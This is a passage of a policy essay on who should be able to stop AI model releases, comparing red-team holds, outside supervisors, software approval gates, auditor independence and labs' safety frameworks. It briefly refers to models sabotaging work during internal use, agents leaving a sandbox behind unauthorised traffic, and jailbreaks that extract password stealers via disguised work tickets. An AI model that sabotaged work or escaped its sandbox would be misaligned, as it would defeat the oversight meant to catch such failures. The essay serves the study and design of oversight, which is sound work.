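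Delaying releases could also do more harm than the reviews prevent. Suppose outside reviewers add a month to each of the 100 releases in the earlier example, 10 of which are dangerous. If each month-long delay does 5 units of harm, the delays do 500 units in total. If the reviewers catch 80% of the dangerous releases, they prevent 400 units, so the lab's customers and the public are worse off overall. Now suppose they review only the 20 most capable models, which include 8 of the dangerous releases. The delays then do 100 units of harm, and the reviews prevent about 320. A short published list of models to review, like the one Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, is therefore important, and so is choosing the right models for it.

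An official who would be blamed for a disaster may be as cautious as a tester in the same position. If a launch needs approval from both the chief executive and the official, the stricter of the two sets the limit. If the chief executive would accept any risk below 20% and the official only risks below 1%, the lab can release only models with a risk below 1%. On the earlier figures, though, a launch is worthwhile at risks up to 10%. A time limit on the official's decision and a quick appeal would help, provided that whoever hears the appeal also counts the harm from delay.

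The opposite danger is capture, where the outsider comes to share the lab's interests. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that many of the people able to supervise a lab will have worked for one or will want to. They suggest fixed terms and a waiting period before anyone moves between a lab and its supervisor. A pooled fund removes the threat that one lab will stop paying, but all the labs could still threaten to stop together, and they share an interest in a lenient supervisor.

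If a government holds the veto, politicians may use it for other purposes. An official could delay a model from a lab that had criticised the president, or quickly approve a dangerous model because the army wanted it. Requiring the government to publish its grounds for a veto and give written reasons for each decision would make abuse easier to challenge in court, but a lab about to lose customers may prefer to give the official what they want. The danger is greatest with a broad licence, under which the lab must persuade the government its model is "safe enough". A power to stop launches only for listed failures leaves less room for abuse, but would not cover failures that nobody thought to list. An independent body with its own funds is harder for a minister to direct, but if its authority rests on a contract, labs can leave.

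A veto over release would also come too late for some of the worst risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The sabotage that Stix and colleagues worry about would happen during internal use, before anyone applied to release a model. The Commission's power to restrict sales does little about a model that hasn't been put on sale. Outsiders have mostly examined internal use by invitation. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

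The proposed supervisor could stop some of this, since the list covers large training runs and agents that leave the sandbox, but only if it noticed the problem in time. Even OpenAI's engineers, who worked there every day, saw some of the unauthorised traffic behind the Hugging Face incident in May 2026 and didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. An outsider would probably have depended on one of them to mention it. So even a lab with an outside supervisor needs its own testers to be able to stop things.

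## What software release practice shows about approval gates

The case for a tester's hold or an outside veto depends on the assumption that a release is safer when someone other than its builders can stop it, but that power might only make the release slower. Software companies have required approval before releases for decades, and the evidence on this practice is more discouraging than a supporter of holds might expect.

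### Microsoft's last check before shipping

Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle is a set of security steps for teams to follow as they build a product. Microsoft's *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* describes a central group that develops the company's security practices, advises the product teams and carries out a Final Security Review before release. Microsoft's 2012 guidance, *Phase 5*, explains how the review works.

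The product team plans the review for four to six weeks before launch, because it can take anything from a few days to six weeks and the team may have to change code. It can't begin until the team has finished the security reviews due earlier in development. The reviewers then do four main things:

1. They read the threat models, which describe how someone might attack the product, and check that the team has dealt with every known threat.
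2. They go back over security bugs that the team postponed or decided not to fix, and compare them with the severity standard for the release.
3. They check the results of automated security tools, and may ask the team to rerun some or try others.
4. They rule on requests for exceptions from teams that can't meet a particular requirement.

If the team has fixed everything, the security adviser certifies the product. If some requirements are unmet but the adviser and the team agree on a compromise, the product passes with exceptions, which the team must log and correct in the next release. If they can't agree, the adviser can't approve the product and the team can't release it.

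The team can then fix the problem or take the dispute to higher management. If it escalates, the adviser and the team write a single report that describes the risk and the business reason for accepting it. The report typically goes to the executive who runs that part of the business and the one responsible for security across the company. The adviser can therefore hold the launch, and the executives see the risk alongside the case for launching. The guidance doesn't specify who decides if the two executives disagree.

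A team fails immediately if it wrongly claims that the rules don't cover its product or if it ships without the sign-off. A similar rule at a lab would stop teams from skipping approval by calling a new model an update.

Much of the adviser's work, like a building inspector's, is applying a severity standard set before the review starts. The rule is that no product passes with a known vulnerability, even one rated "Low", but an adviser can use their judgement to grant an exception if the overall risk seems tolerable. The strictness of the review therefore depends on how freely advisers grant exceptions. The guidance gives no figures on how often they refused or what their refusals prevented. Microsoft evidently didn't expect the review to catch everything, because it also made teams name people it could call at any hour if someone found a flaw after launch.

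### What the surveys found

The best-known evidence against approval steps comes from DORA, a research programme now at Google that surveys people who build and run software. It studies DevOps, the practice of having developers and the staff who run live systems work closely together, usually releasing small changes often. Many companies instead have a change advisory board, a committee that must approve other teams' changes before they go live.

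Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014) drew on more than 9,200 responses from 110 countries. It found that teams that needed outside approval released changes more slowly or less often and recovered from failures no faster. The approvals had "only a negligible effect on reducing failed changes".

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* looked at the question again with almost 1,000 new respondents. It sorted them into four groups, from "elite" to "low" performers, based on how often their organisation released changes, how long a finished change took to go live, how long it took to restore service after a failure, and what share of changes failed. People whose organisations sent significant changes to a board or a senior manager for approval were 2.6 times more likely to be in the low group. DORA also looked for evidence that formal approval went with fewer failures and found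 none. Forsgren, Humble and Kim, who worked on the surveys, had already concluded in their 2018 book *Accelerate* that outside approval was "worse than having no change approval process at all", as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

DORA's explanation is that teams waiting for approval save up their changes and release them in bigger batches. Suppose each change has a 1.6% chance of causing an incident, which was the average at a sample of British financial firms in 2019. A team that releases 100 changes one at a time can expect one or two incidents, and each time it will know which change to undo. If it releases all 100 together, and the faults are independent, there is an 80% chance of at least one incident, and any of the 100 changes could be the cause. The expected number of faults is the same, but they are harder to find in a batch and may do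 more damage before the team finds them.

### How much the surveys can show

The finding about speed is easy to believe, since waiting for a committee takes time. The finding about safety is much weaker.

DORA itself observes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals, so companies with unreliable software would tend to have more approval boards even if the boards helped. A survey that questions people only once can't show whether approvals cause failures or result from them. DORA nevertheless warns that adding approvals "will make things worse".

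The survey also measured failures crudely. Respondents chose from bands, and the best band covered every failure rate from 0% to 15%. If a board at one of those financial firms had halved the incident rate from 3.2% to 1.6%, the firm would have given the same answer before and after. In 2014 the failure rate didn't correlate with any specific practice, including the automated testing that DORA recommends, so the lack of a correlation with boards is weak evidence that they don't reduce failures.

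DORA found its respondents through email lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so they probably came mostly from organisations already interested in DevOps. Because this wasn't a random sample, the stated 3% margin of error doesn't apply.

For a red team, the definition of failure matters most. DORA counted changes that degraded a service and needed a repair, such as an update that took a website down. A model that helps a thief write a password stealer wouldn't count as a failure under that definition. The surveys therefore provide little evidence about whether Microsoft's review, which looks for security holes, works, and they don't measure harm to people outside the company.

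Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, a separate survey, reached a similar conclusion and has similar weaknesses. It found that 83% of firms with heavy approval procedures were highly inefficient, compared with 9% of firms with light ones. But Puppet, which sold automation software, defined efficiency partly as needing only one approval, so some of that gap follows from the definition. Staff at the firms with the most approvals had the most confidence in their procedures, although those firms scored low on the success of their changes and people often approved changes with little scrutiny or bypassed the process. A lab's confidence in its release review is therefore poor evidence that the review works.

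### A million changes at financial firms

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had better data, because it analysed more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes the regulator examined. At some firms, the board had rejected none. The FCA suggested that boards might be doing "flight control" more than assurance, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*. In other words, they may mostly keep changes from conflicting with each other.

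A 90% approval rate doesn't by itself show that a board is failing, though a board that never rejects a proposal is harder to defend. In the earlier example of 100 releases, fairly good testers let 83 through, and teams that expect hard questions may fix their proposals before the meeting.

The FCA also found that changes were more successful at firms with strong governance and risk management. Like DORA's finding, this is only a correlation, but it points in the opposite direction. Both findings could be right if good oversight consists mainly of things other than a committee's vote, such as testing and clear responsibility.

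Technology changes caused 7.4% of the incidents that customers noticed, but 24% of the incidents that firms rated most severe. An approval step that stopped only a few of the worst changes could therefore be worth having even if the overall failure rate barely fell.

### Checks closer to the work

DORA would replace the board with checks during development. Its *Streamlining change approval* recommends that another developer review each change before it joins the main code, which satisfies separation of duties. Automated tests then run on every change and can block it, for example if it would push computing costs above a limit. The team releases each change separately and monitors the result, so a fault is easy to trace and undo.

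A colleague who reviews code is likely to understand it better than a distant committee would. But that colleague usually has the same manager and the same deadline as the author, so peer review is better for catching mistakes than for resisting pressure to launch.

DORA recommends extra scrutiny for high-risk changes and still wants boards to weigh in on decisions between "time-to-market and business risk", a description that fits the release of a major AI model fairly well. *Accelerate* may also have found that requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant link with performance. That finding deserves less weight because it comes from *Management Practices for Software*, a set of anonymous notes on the book. If the notes are accurate, the case against approval applies mostly to requiring approval for every change.

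### Error budgets

Google sets its rule for stopping releases before anyone is arguing about a particular one. Its product developers do well by launching features quickly, while its site reliability engineers, who keep services running, do well when nothing breaks. Google's *Embracing Risk* acknowledges that the balance between such teams can depend on how well each side negotiates. Google replaces much of that negotiation with an error budget, a numerical limit on how unreliable a service may be.

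The product managers first set a target, such as serving 99.9% of requests successfully. The remaining 0.1% is the budget, so a service that gets a million requests in four weeks can fail 1,000 of them. A monitoring system counts the failures, and the developers may keep releasing while some of the budget is left. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives a sample policy for an online game. Under this policy, once the service exceeds its budget, the team halts all releases except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service is back within its target. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation or what to do.

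The budget also gives developers a reason to test more and release more slowly as it shrinks, because a bad release could block their next launch. A lab might get the same benefit from the 0.1% limit on disguised requests for password stealers. If the head of product knew months ahead that a higher rate would stop the launch, they would want the builders to find the problem early.

Google says an error budget depends on reliability engineers having the authority to stop launches, so the budget is a rule for using a hold and can't replace one. Google also lets a team that is struggling to launch features loosen its reliability target, which is reasonable for a photo service whose users won't notice. At a lab under deadline, the same freedom could let people waive the limit, so anyone who wants to raise it above 0.1% after seeing the test results should have to use the override procedure.

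Google treats some failures as more serious than others. If an address book sometimes fails to load profile pictures, the engineers should fix it soon. If it shows one user's private contacts to another, Google thinks it would be appropriate to take down the whole service during the investigation. Alvidrez (2015), in slides from Google, advised teams to use their error budgets on risks that are "easily reversible". An AI lab can sensibly set an error budget for clumsy answers and brief outages, but not for a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

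### Why a new model is harder to release in small steps

When an ordinary software update breaks something, engineers can often find the responsible change and remove it. A new model behaves more like one very large change, because training adjusts billions of numbers together. If the model complies with a harmful request disguised as a work ticket, there is no single line of code to remove. Further training to stop this may also make the model refuse honest security staff, so testers have to check much more than the original fault.

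The closest category to a model release in the FCA's data is the major change. Major changes were twice as likely as standard changes to cause an incident, and people at the regulator's workshops said this was because they were complex and couldn't be broken into smaller pieces. DORA's advice to make changes smaller is good for those who can follow it, but it doesn't cover how to release a change that can't be split.

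Many of a model's failures are also harder to detect. Monitoring catches a crashed website within minutes, but a thief who gets a working password stealer from a model looks like any other satisfied user. Suppose a million conversations include 50 harmful ones, and an automated monitor wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. Staff would have to read about 1,000 false alarms to find at most 50 real cases. They could manage that, but a service with a billion conversations would produce a million false alarms. Without a reliable count of failures, the lab can't tell whether it has exceeded its budget.

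A cautious rollout also helps less than it does with ordinary software. Companies often give an update to a small share of users first, which Google calls canarying. Suppose the imaginary lab gives its model to 1% of users for two weeks. If the first year's 50 expected attackers are spread evenly across users and weeks, the trial has only about a 2% chance of including any of them. The trial would quickly reveal a fault that ordinary users run into, such as wrong answers about medicines. But the red team has to find the faults that only attackers look for before the model is released, whereas a website's operators can rely on monitoring to find faults after release.

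Another difference is that a week's wait for approval would cripple a team that releases software several times a day but matter much less to a lab that launches a major model every few months. Some of the lab's review can also overlap with other preparations. DORA's warning about batches still applies, however. If a lab put every small update through the full review, its builders might save up improvements for one bigger update, which the red team would find harder to test.

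Red-teamers also know more about what they are judging than the boards in these surveys do. They have spent weeks attacking the model, while most members of a change advisory board haven't worked on the change they review. DORA criticizes these boards because people so far from a change may not understand its effects. The evidence is therefore a stronger argument against having a committee of executives approve models from a summary than against letting testers stop a launch because of something they found.

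### Which AI releases resemble ordinary software

The case against separate approval is strongest for releases that a lab can divide, observe and undo. Labs make many such releases, although these get less attention than new models.

| Release | Can the lab divide it into small changes? | Can the lab undo it? | Does the case against separate approval apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New feature or bug fix in the app around a model | Yes | Yes, usually within minutes | Yes |
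| Stricter filter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Looser filter on dangerous requests | Yes | The setting, but not the answers already given | Only to routine adjustments |
| Further training of a model already on sale | Partly | It can return to the old version | Partly |
| New model on the lab's own computers | No, though it can widen access in steps | It can withdraw access, but not undo harm | Very little |
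| Published weights | No | No | No |

A lab should probably follow DORA's advice for changes to the app and leave approval to colleagues and automated tests. If the red team had to sign off on a new button, it would have less time to attack the model. A stricter filter can annoy customers, but the lab will hear about it and can reverse the change.

Loosening a filter needs more care because a change that looks small in the code can have large effects. An engineer might alter one number, pass peer review and have the new setting live within the hour, and the model might then give out harmful instructions that nobody can take back. Automated tests could still handle most cases by replaying known attacks and blocking the change if more of them succeed than an agreed limit allows.

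Further training falls in between. The lab can keep the old version ready and test both versions against the same attacks, so most updates could go out without a separate review. But training a model to be more helpful with spreadsheets may also make it better at helping people write password stealers. An update that exceeds a limit or gives the model a substantially new ability should get the same review as a new model.

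Microsoft's review is a closer precedent for releasing a new model than a daily software update is. Microsoft makes a similar distinction in a later account of its process, which says that new features and material changes undergo a final security and privacy review before release. This shows that a large company can hold releases for review as part of normal business, but it doesn't show how much harm the hold prevented.

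Published weights most resemble software that companies once shipped on discs. A company could still issue a patch for that software, and most customers had a reason to install it, but someone who has downloaded a model to misuse it has good reason to keep the faulty version.

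## What makes a red team independent

A lab can give its red team the power to hold a release and still launch a dangerous model, because the testers may miss a flaw or play down one they find. The usual remedy is to make the team independent, but a team can be free of one kind of pressure and still fully exposed to another.

### Three kinds of independence

The most useful definition of independence comes from people who check software for spacecraft and weapons, work they call independent verification and validation. Verification means showing that the software matches its specification, and validation means showing that it meets its users' needs. According to the training company Tonex, the engineering standard IEEE 1012 counts this work as independent when the organisation doing it is "technically, managerially, and financially independent" of the developers. NASA's *Independent Verification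 and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) refers readers to the same standard for definitions.

A fuller explanation is in the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993).

- Technical independence: the checkers didn't help build the system, and they form their own view of what could go wrong. They use their own tools where they can, and run extra tests on any tools they have to share with the builders.
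- Managerial independence: the checkers work outside the builders' organisation. They choose what to examine, which methods to use, when to do the work and which problems to pursue.
- Financial independence: someone outside the builders' organisation controls the checkers' budget.

The council also wanted checkers to give their findings to the builders and to senior managers at the same time. At a lab, this would stop the builders from negotiating a milder version before anyone else had read the original.

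The US Navy had all three kinds of independence on its Trident submarine programme, where one naval laboratory wrote the software and a separate one checked it. A lab's own red team can't be that independent, because one company employs both the testers and the builders. The council called such a team "internal" if it reported to a different level of management from the builders, and "embedded" if it reported to the same level. It considered embedded checkers barely independent. (The embedded evaluators now at Anthropic and OpenAI are different, since other organisations employ them.) NASA's *SWE-141*, an entry in the agency's software handbook, is stricter and rules out any checker from a company associated with the developer.

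### Two out of three

Suppose the imaginary lab's red team has its own budget and reports to the chief executive, but counts successes with a grading program that the builders wrote. The program detects a password stealer only when it arrives as one complete file. Nine of the 12 harmful answers arrived in pieces, so the team reports 3 successes in 400 attempts instead of 12. Nobody has lied, but the count is wrong because the team lacks technical independence. If the builders also used that program to train the model, the problem is worse, because training will have removed most of the failures that the program detects and left the ones it misses.

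A red team with its own tools and money can still fail if the head of product must approve its test plan. The head of product might cut the disguised work tickets from the plan as unrealistic, and the lab would have no findings from those tests to discuss.

A red team's funding is easier to overlook than its reporting line. The National Research Council found that the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center had managerial independence because it reported to the centre's director, not to the shuttle programme. But the programme provided part of the money for the office's software checks. The council didn't report that the programme had abused its control of this money, but warned in general that whoever controls funding can divert it or use it to apply pressure. The Pentagon's test office lost most of its staff in much the same way.

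At the lab, the head of product might pay for only 400 attempts when the team needs about 3,000 to show that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A report of one successful attack in 400 would be accurate, but it wouldn't establish whether the rate is that low. Under the hold described earlier, an inconclusive test blocks release, which would give the head of product a reason to pay for more attempts. A well-designed hold can partly make up for a lack of financial independence, at least for failures that have a set limit. But it doesn't protect the open-ended search for new attacks, which a small budget would quietly shorten.

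NASA's handbook requires independent checks for some projects, including crewed missions and those that cost more than $1 billion, and says someone outside the development organisation should control the money for these checks. But if the central programme can't afford to check a project, the project must pay for the work itself or obtain a waiver. Paying gives the project some of the influence that the rule was meant to remove.

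### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that these arrangements change what inspectors report comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat, which they describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution in three seasons each year and report it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

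The sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report showed.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
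4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59% were over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

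The new system cut these false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Better auditors joining the new system can't explain the whole change, because some firms worked under both systems at once. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers had assigned and paid them. (Comparing those firms' readings with the back-checks points the same way, but less precisely.)

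About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings normally vary). A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of that gap, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The improvement was mostly in water pollution and came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

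Only the worst polluters improved, probably because of how the regulator responded to violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They couldn't tell how much each of the four parts contributed, because every plant in the new system got all four. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. They also think the parts depend on each other, because an auditor who got higher pay but no back-checks could keep the money and go on inventing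 readings.

### What a lab could copy

The auditors in Gujarat became much more honest during the experiment, although they gained no new powers and still couldn't close a plant. That result supports having a red team that only reports. But the plants cut their pollution only where the regulator was likely to act on the report, and it was unlikely to act against plants slightly over the limit. An honest red team would likewise have little effect if the chief executive ignored it.

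Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a central pool for their outside supervisor, but a lab can't easily copy this for its own employees. The board could set the red team's budget instead. When the lab hires outside testers, someone other than the product team could pick the firm at random from an approved list and pay a fixed fee. That would remove the reward for being known as an easy tester.

Back-checks are harder to adapt to red teaming. Two people who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, and a second tester can likewise rerun 400 recorded attempts. But a red team's most serious failure is an attack it didn't find or didn't mention, and rerunning the recorded attempts won't reveal it.

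A lab could have two teams attack the same model without sharing notes, then use the overlap in their findings to estimate how many jailbreaks both missed. Suppose the first team finds 20 jailbreaks, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's jailbreaks. If it is equally good at finding the others, its 15 are about half of the total, so there are about 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain. The number remaining is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

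The lab could also secretly train a weakness into a test copy of the model and see whether the red team's report includes it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal by Rahman, which is to change something secretly and see whether the inspector reports it. If the team missed the weakness, the lab would learn about the team's skill. It would be more worrying if the testers' logs showed that they had found the weakness but the report left it out.

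### Effective challenge in banks

Banks have a similar problem with financial models, such as formulas that predict which borrowers will default. A trader or loan officer may like a formula that makes risks look small. In 2011 the Federal Reserve told American banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", which it said depended on incentives, competence and influence.

The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) adopts the same idea and explains the three terms. Challengers have better incentives when they are separate from the model's developers and when their pay encourages criticism. They need enough technical knowledge to do the analysis. They also need enough influence to get others to act on their findings, which comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from higher management.

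The three kinds of independence don't cover influence. A red team could have its own tools, boss and budget and still write excellent reports that nobody reads. Those reports wouldn't meet the FDIC's definition of a challenge, which has to "produce appropriate changes".

Financial independence mostly concerns the team's budget, but each tester also has personal incentives. If a tester owns $1 million of the lab's shares and a month's delay would cut their value by 2%, a hold that caused that delay would cost the tester $20,000, even if the board controlled the red team's entire budget. Similarly, the FDIC says that staff who use a bank's models are less likely to question a result that works to their advantage, so the bank should also seek criticism from people outside that line of business.

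Three US agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge in slightly different words. Challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. But supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, though the agencies promised to ask for information about banks' use of such systems "in the near future", according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Effective challenge is still a good idea for labs to borrow, even though the guidance doesn't currently cover the kind of model they make.

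The new guidance also says that the quality of a review depends on its rigour "rather than on organizational structure". The Gujarat experiment is a reason to doubt this, because structure affects how rigorous people choose to be. The same auditing firms, with the same skills, reported differently when someone else chose and paid them. Bank staff on fixed salaries face weaker pressure than an auditor whom the client can replace, so the regulators may be right that a bank doesn't need a particular organisation chart.

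### What an independent team still needs

A red team has to test the model that customers will get, with the same safeguards. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain why reading documents isn't enough in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. The credit agency Equifax's written procedures for handling security flaws would have reassured someone who read nothing else, but in 2017 hackers broke in through known flaws that the company hadn't patched.

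Giving testers full access is risky because a stolen copy of the model's weights could do great harm. The lab can limit that risk without shutting testers out. OpenAI, for example, let Apollo Research read the private reasoning of o3 and o4-mini for a set period and at a limited rate. If testers still can't get enough access, Gomez and colleagues want them to offer only "limited assurance" and explain what they couldn't check. The same label would suit a red team that tested the model before the builders had finished the filter.

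An independent red team can still have too little time. The National Research Council's independent checkers had to fit their schedule within the project's. The council thought tight deadlines and large software changes called for more checking, but noted that deadlines and tight budgets can lead managers to cut it. At a lab, the testing period should therefore start from the last significant change to the model or its safeguards. If it starts on a fixed date, every delay by the builders shortens the testing.

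The team also needs to be able to go to the board without going through the person it is criticising, and its members need protection if they do. Rosenbacke and colleagues say the pay and promotion of anyone who challenges a decision shouldn't depend on that decision going ahead. They compare the protection to a cord on Toyota's production line that any worker can pull, without punishment, to stop the factory. They would also keep challengers' names out of the public record so that junior staff can object safely.

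The last condition is that the red team has a right to a written answer to its warnings. Without this right, a team that can only report has almost no protection against its warnings going unanswered. If a launch went badly, Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge the decision rather than the outcome, partly by whether the executive had answered the warning in writing. This right is weaker than the power to hold a release, since the executive can write "we accept this risk" and launch the same afternoon. But the executive has to read the finding first, and can't later claim not to have known about it.

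### Someone to check the testers

An executive can gradually take these protections away, for example by shortening the testing period or sending the team's reports to a different committee. Many companies have an internal audit team that could notice this. Internal auditors check whether a company's risk management works, and they report to the board instead of to senior managers.

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, places internal auditors in the Three Lines Model, a common scheme for managing risk. The first line makes the product and is responsible for its risks. The second helps the first manage those risks and challenges its decisions. Internal audit is the third line and tells the board how well the other two are doing. A lab's red team would usually belong to the second line. The auditors wouldn't repeat its attacks, but they could check whether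 the team received the final model, whether anyone punished a tester, and whether the chief executive signed every override. Schuett adds that the auditors could also be a confidential contact for whistleblowers on staff.

Gomez and colleagues would separate internal auditors from both the safety and product teams, and make sure the auditors' rewards don't depend on a model's release. This separation makes recruitment difficult because the people who understand the systems best already work on them. A former safety engineer might end up auditing a safeguard they recently designed. A cooling-off period would prevent this by barring auditors from reviewing their own recent work for a fixed time. Gomez and colleagues don't specify how long, but they cite a figure of one major release about every 110 days, so a one-year period would cover roughly three releases.

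Red teams should have the same rule. An engineer who joins the red team from the group that built the filter can explain to colleagues how it works, but shouldn't decide whether an attack on it succeeded.

Outside auditors can do some or all of this work. Gomez and colleagues favour a mix in which a chief auditor employed by the lab brings in specialists, and only the lab's own auditors see the most sensitive material. Schuett warns that senior managers can capture internal auditors too, and that auditors' usefulness depends on their ability to recognise bad practice. Another layer of checking helps most if the board reads what it receives.

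### What distance costs

Testers who are further from the builders are more objective but less well informed. The US Air Force told the National Research Council that independent checkers found errors others would have missed, but that the further they were from the developers' daily work, the longer their findings took to arrive. A finding is much less useful after launch than a month before. Outside testers also spend time learning things the builders already know, such as which part of the training went badly.

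Testers close to the builders have the opposite weakness. The council worried that they would share the builders' assumptions, feel pressure from colleagues, and unconsciously approve the group's mistakes.

A red team's usefulness depends on how many serious flaws it both finds and reports fully. Suppose a team close to the developers finds 60% of them but plays down 40% of those, so the chief executive gets a clear account of 36%. A more distant team finds 40% and reports 95% of those, which comes to 38%. The two are almost equally useful, and the closer team would be the better choice if it became slightly more candid.

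A lab that used both teams would learn of about 60% of the flaws if the teams' misses were unrelated. The misses are likely to be partly related, since some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Even so, adding a second team with different weaknesses may help more than making the first one more independent of the lab.

Much of the harm from distance also comes from separating testers and builders in ways that independence doesn't require. In arrangements like the Navy's, the checkers usually work closely with the developers so that the developers can act on results quickly. A lab could give its red team a separate boss and budget but let it read the builders' notes, attend their meetings and ask them questions. The builders would have no say in the grading, the test plan or the testers' careers. Some testers will still befriend builders and go easier on them, which is one more reason to have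 someone else repeat part of the work.

### A checklist for one team

The imaginary lab has eight red-teamers, and its website calls them independent. The table tests that description.

| Condition | Question | What the lab does | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical independence | Do the testers avoid judging their own work, and use their own tools? | Two testers helped write the filter last spring, and the team uses the builders' grading program | No |
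| Managerial independence | Does the team choose its own attacks and report outside the builders' chain? | It chooses them, and its leader reports to the chief executive | Yes |
| Financial independence | Who controls its staff numbers and computing time? | The head of product | No |
| Access | Does it test the final model with the final safeguards? | Yes, and it can read the builders' notes | Yes |
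| Time | How long does it have after the last significant change? | Nine days | No |
| Route to the board | Can its leader speak to directors alone? | Once a year, with slides that the chief executive approves | Partly |
| Protection | What does a tester lose by delaying a launch? | Part of the annual bonus | No |
| Written answer | Must someone reply to each serious finding? | Yes, within five days | Yes |
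| Back-checks | Does anyone repeat or test the team's work? | No | No |

The red team is not fully independent, although its leader reports to the chief executive. The head of product can shrink the team, and the testers' bonuses depend on the launch date, so they lose money if they find something serious. These two problems should be fixed first, since they could affect every finding the team makes. The board can fix both without hiring anyone, by taking over the team's budget and removing the launch date from the testers' bonuses.

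The two former filter engineers should stop grading attacks on the filter until their cooling-off period ends. The team also needs its own grading program. Until it has one, people can read a random sample of the answers that the builders' program marked harmless. If they read 100 of those 397 answers and found two harmful ones, the team could expect about eight in the full set and would know not to trust the program.

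Time is the hardest problem to fix, because someone has to test each repair to the filter. The lab could freeze the model and its safeguards three weeks before launch and restart the three weeks if anyone changed them significantly. The builders would then have a good reason to finish early, and the head of product would see how long a late change delays the launch.

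## Who tests, who advises and who decides under the labs' written rules

AI labs publish safety frameworks that explain how they look for the most serious dangers in a model and who decides what to do about the results. Under the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Amazon, red teams report their findings to other people and have no power to hold a release themselves.

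In the table, OpenAI's row is based on version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. Anthropic's row is based on version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026. The other rows are based on frameworks that the companies published in 2025 and may have revised since.

| Lab | Who tests | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who appoints the advisers |
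|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff, sometimes with outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Anthropic | Staff, sometimes with outsiders | Internal experts, who draft a risk report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No one named, but some cases need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Not specified |
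| Google DeepMind | Staff, sometimes with outsiders | Staff, who draft a response plan | Company safety councils | Not specified | Not specified |
| Microsoft | Staff, sometimes with outsiders | Staff, who make a case for deployment | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Not specified | Not specified |
| Meta | Staff, sometimes with outsiders | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | Not specified | Not specified |
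| xAI | Staff, sometimes with outsiders | Not specified | Not specified, though "risk owners" answer for particular risks | Not specified | Not specified |
| Amazon | Staff, sometimes with outsiders | Staff, who report on safeguards | Senior leadership | Not specified | Not specified |

Microsoft's row is a little surprising. A security adviser there can hold back ordinary software until two executives have seen the dispute, but the company's framework for its most capable AI models describes only a recommendation that executives may accept or reject. The software rules may well apply to these AI products too, in which case an adviser could still stop a launch over a security hole.

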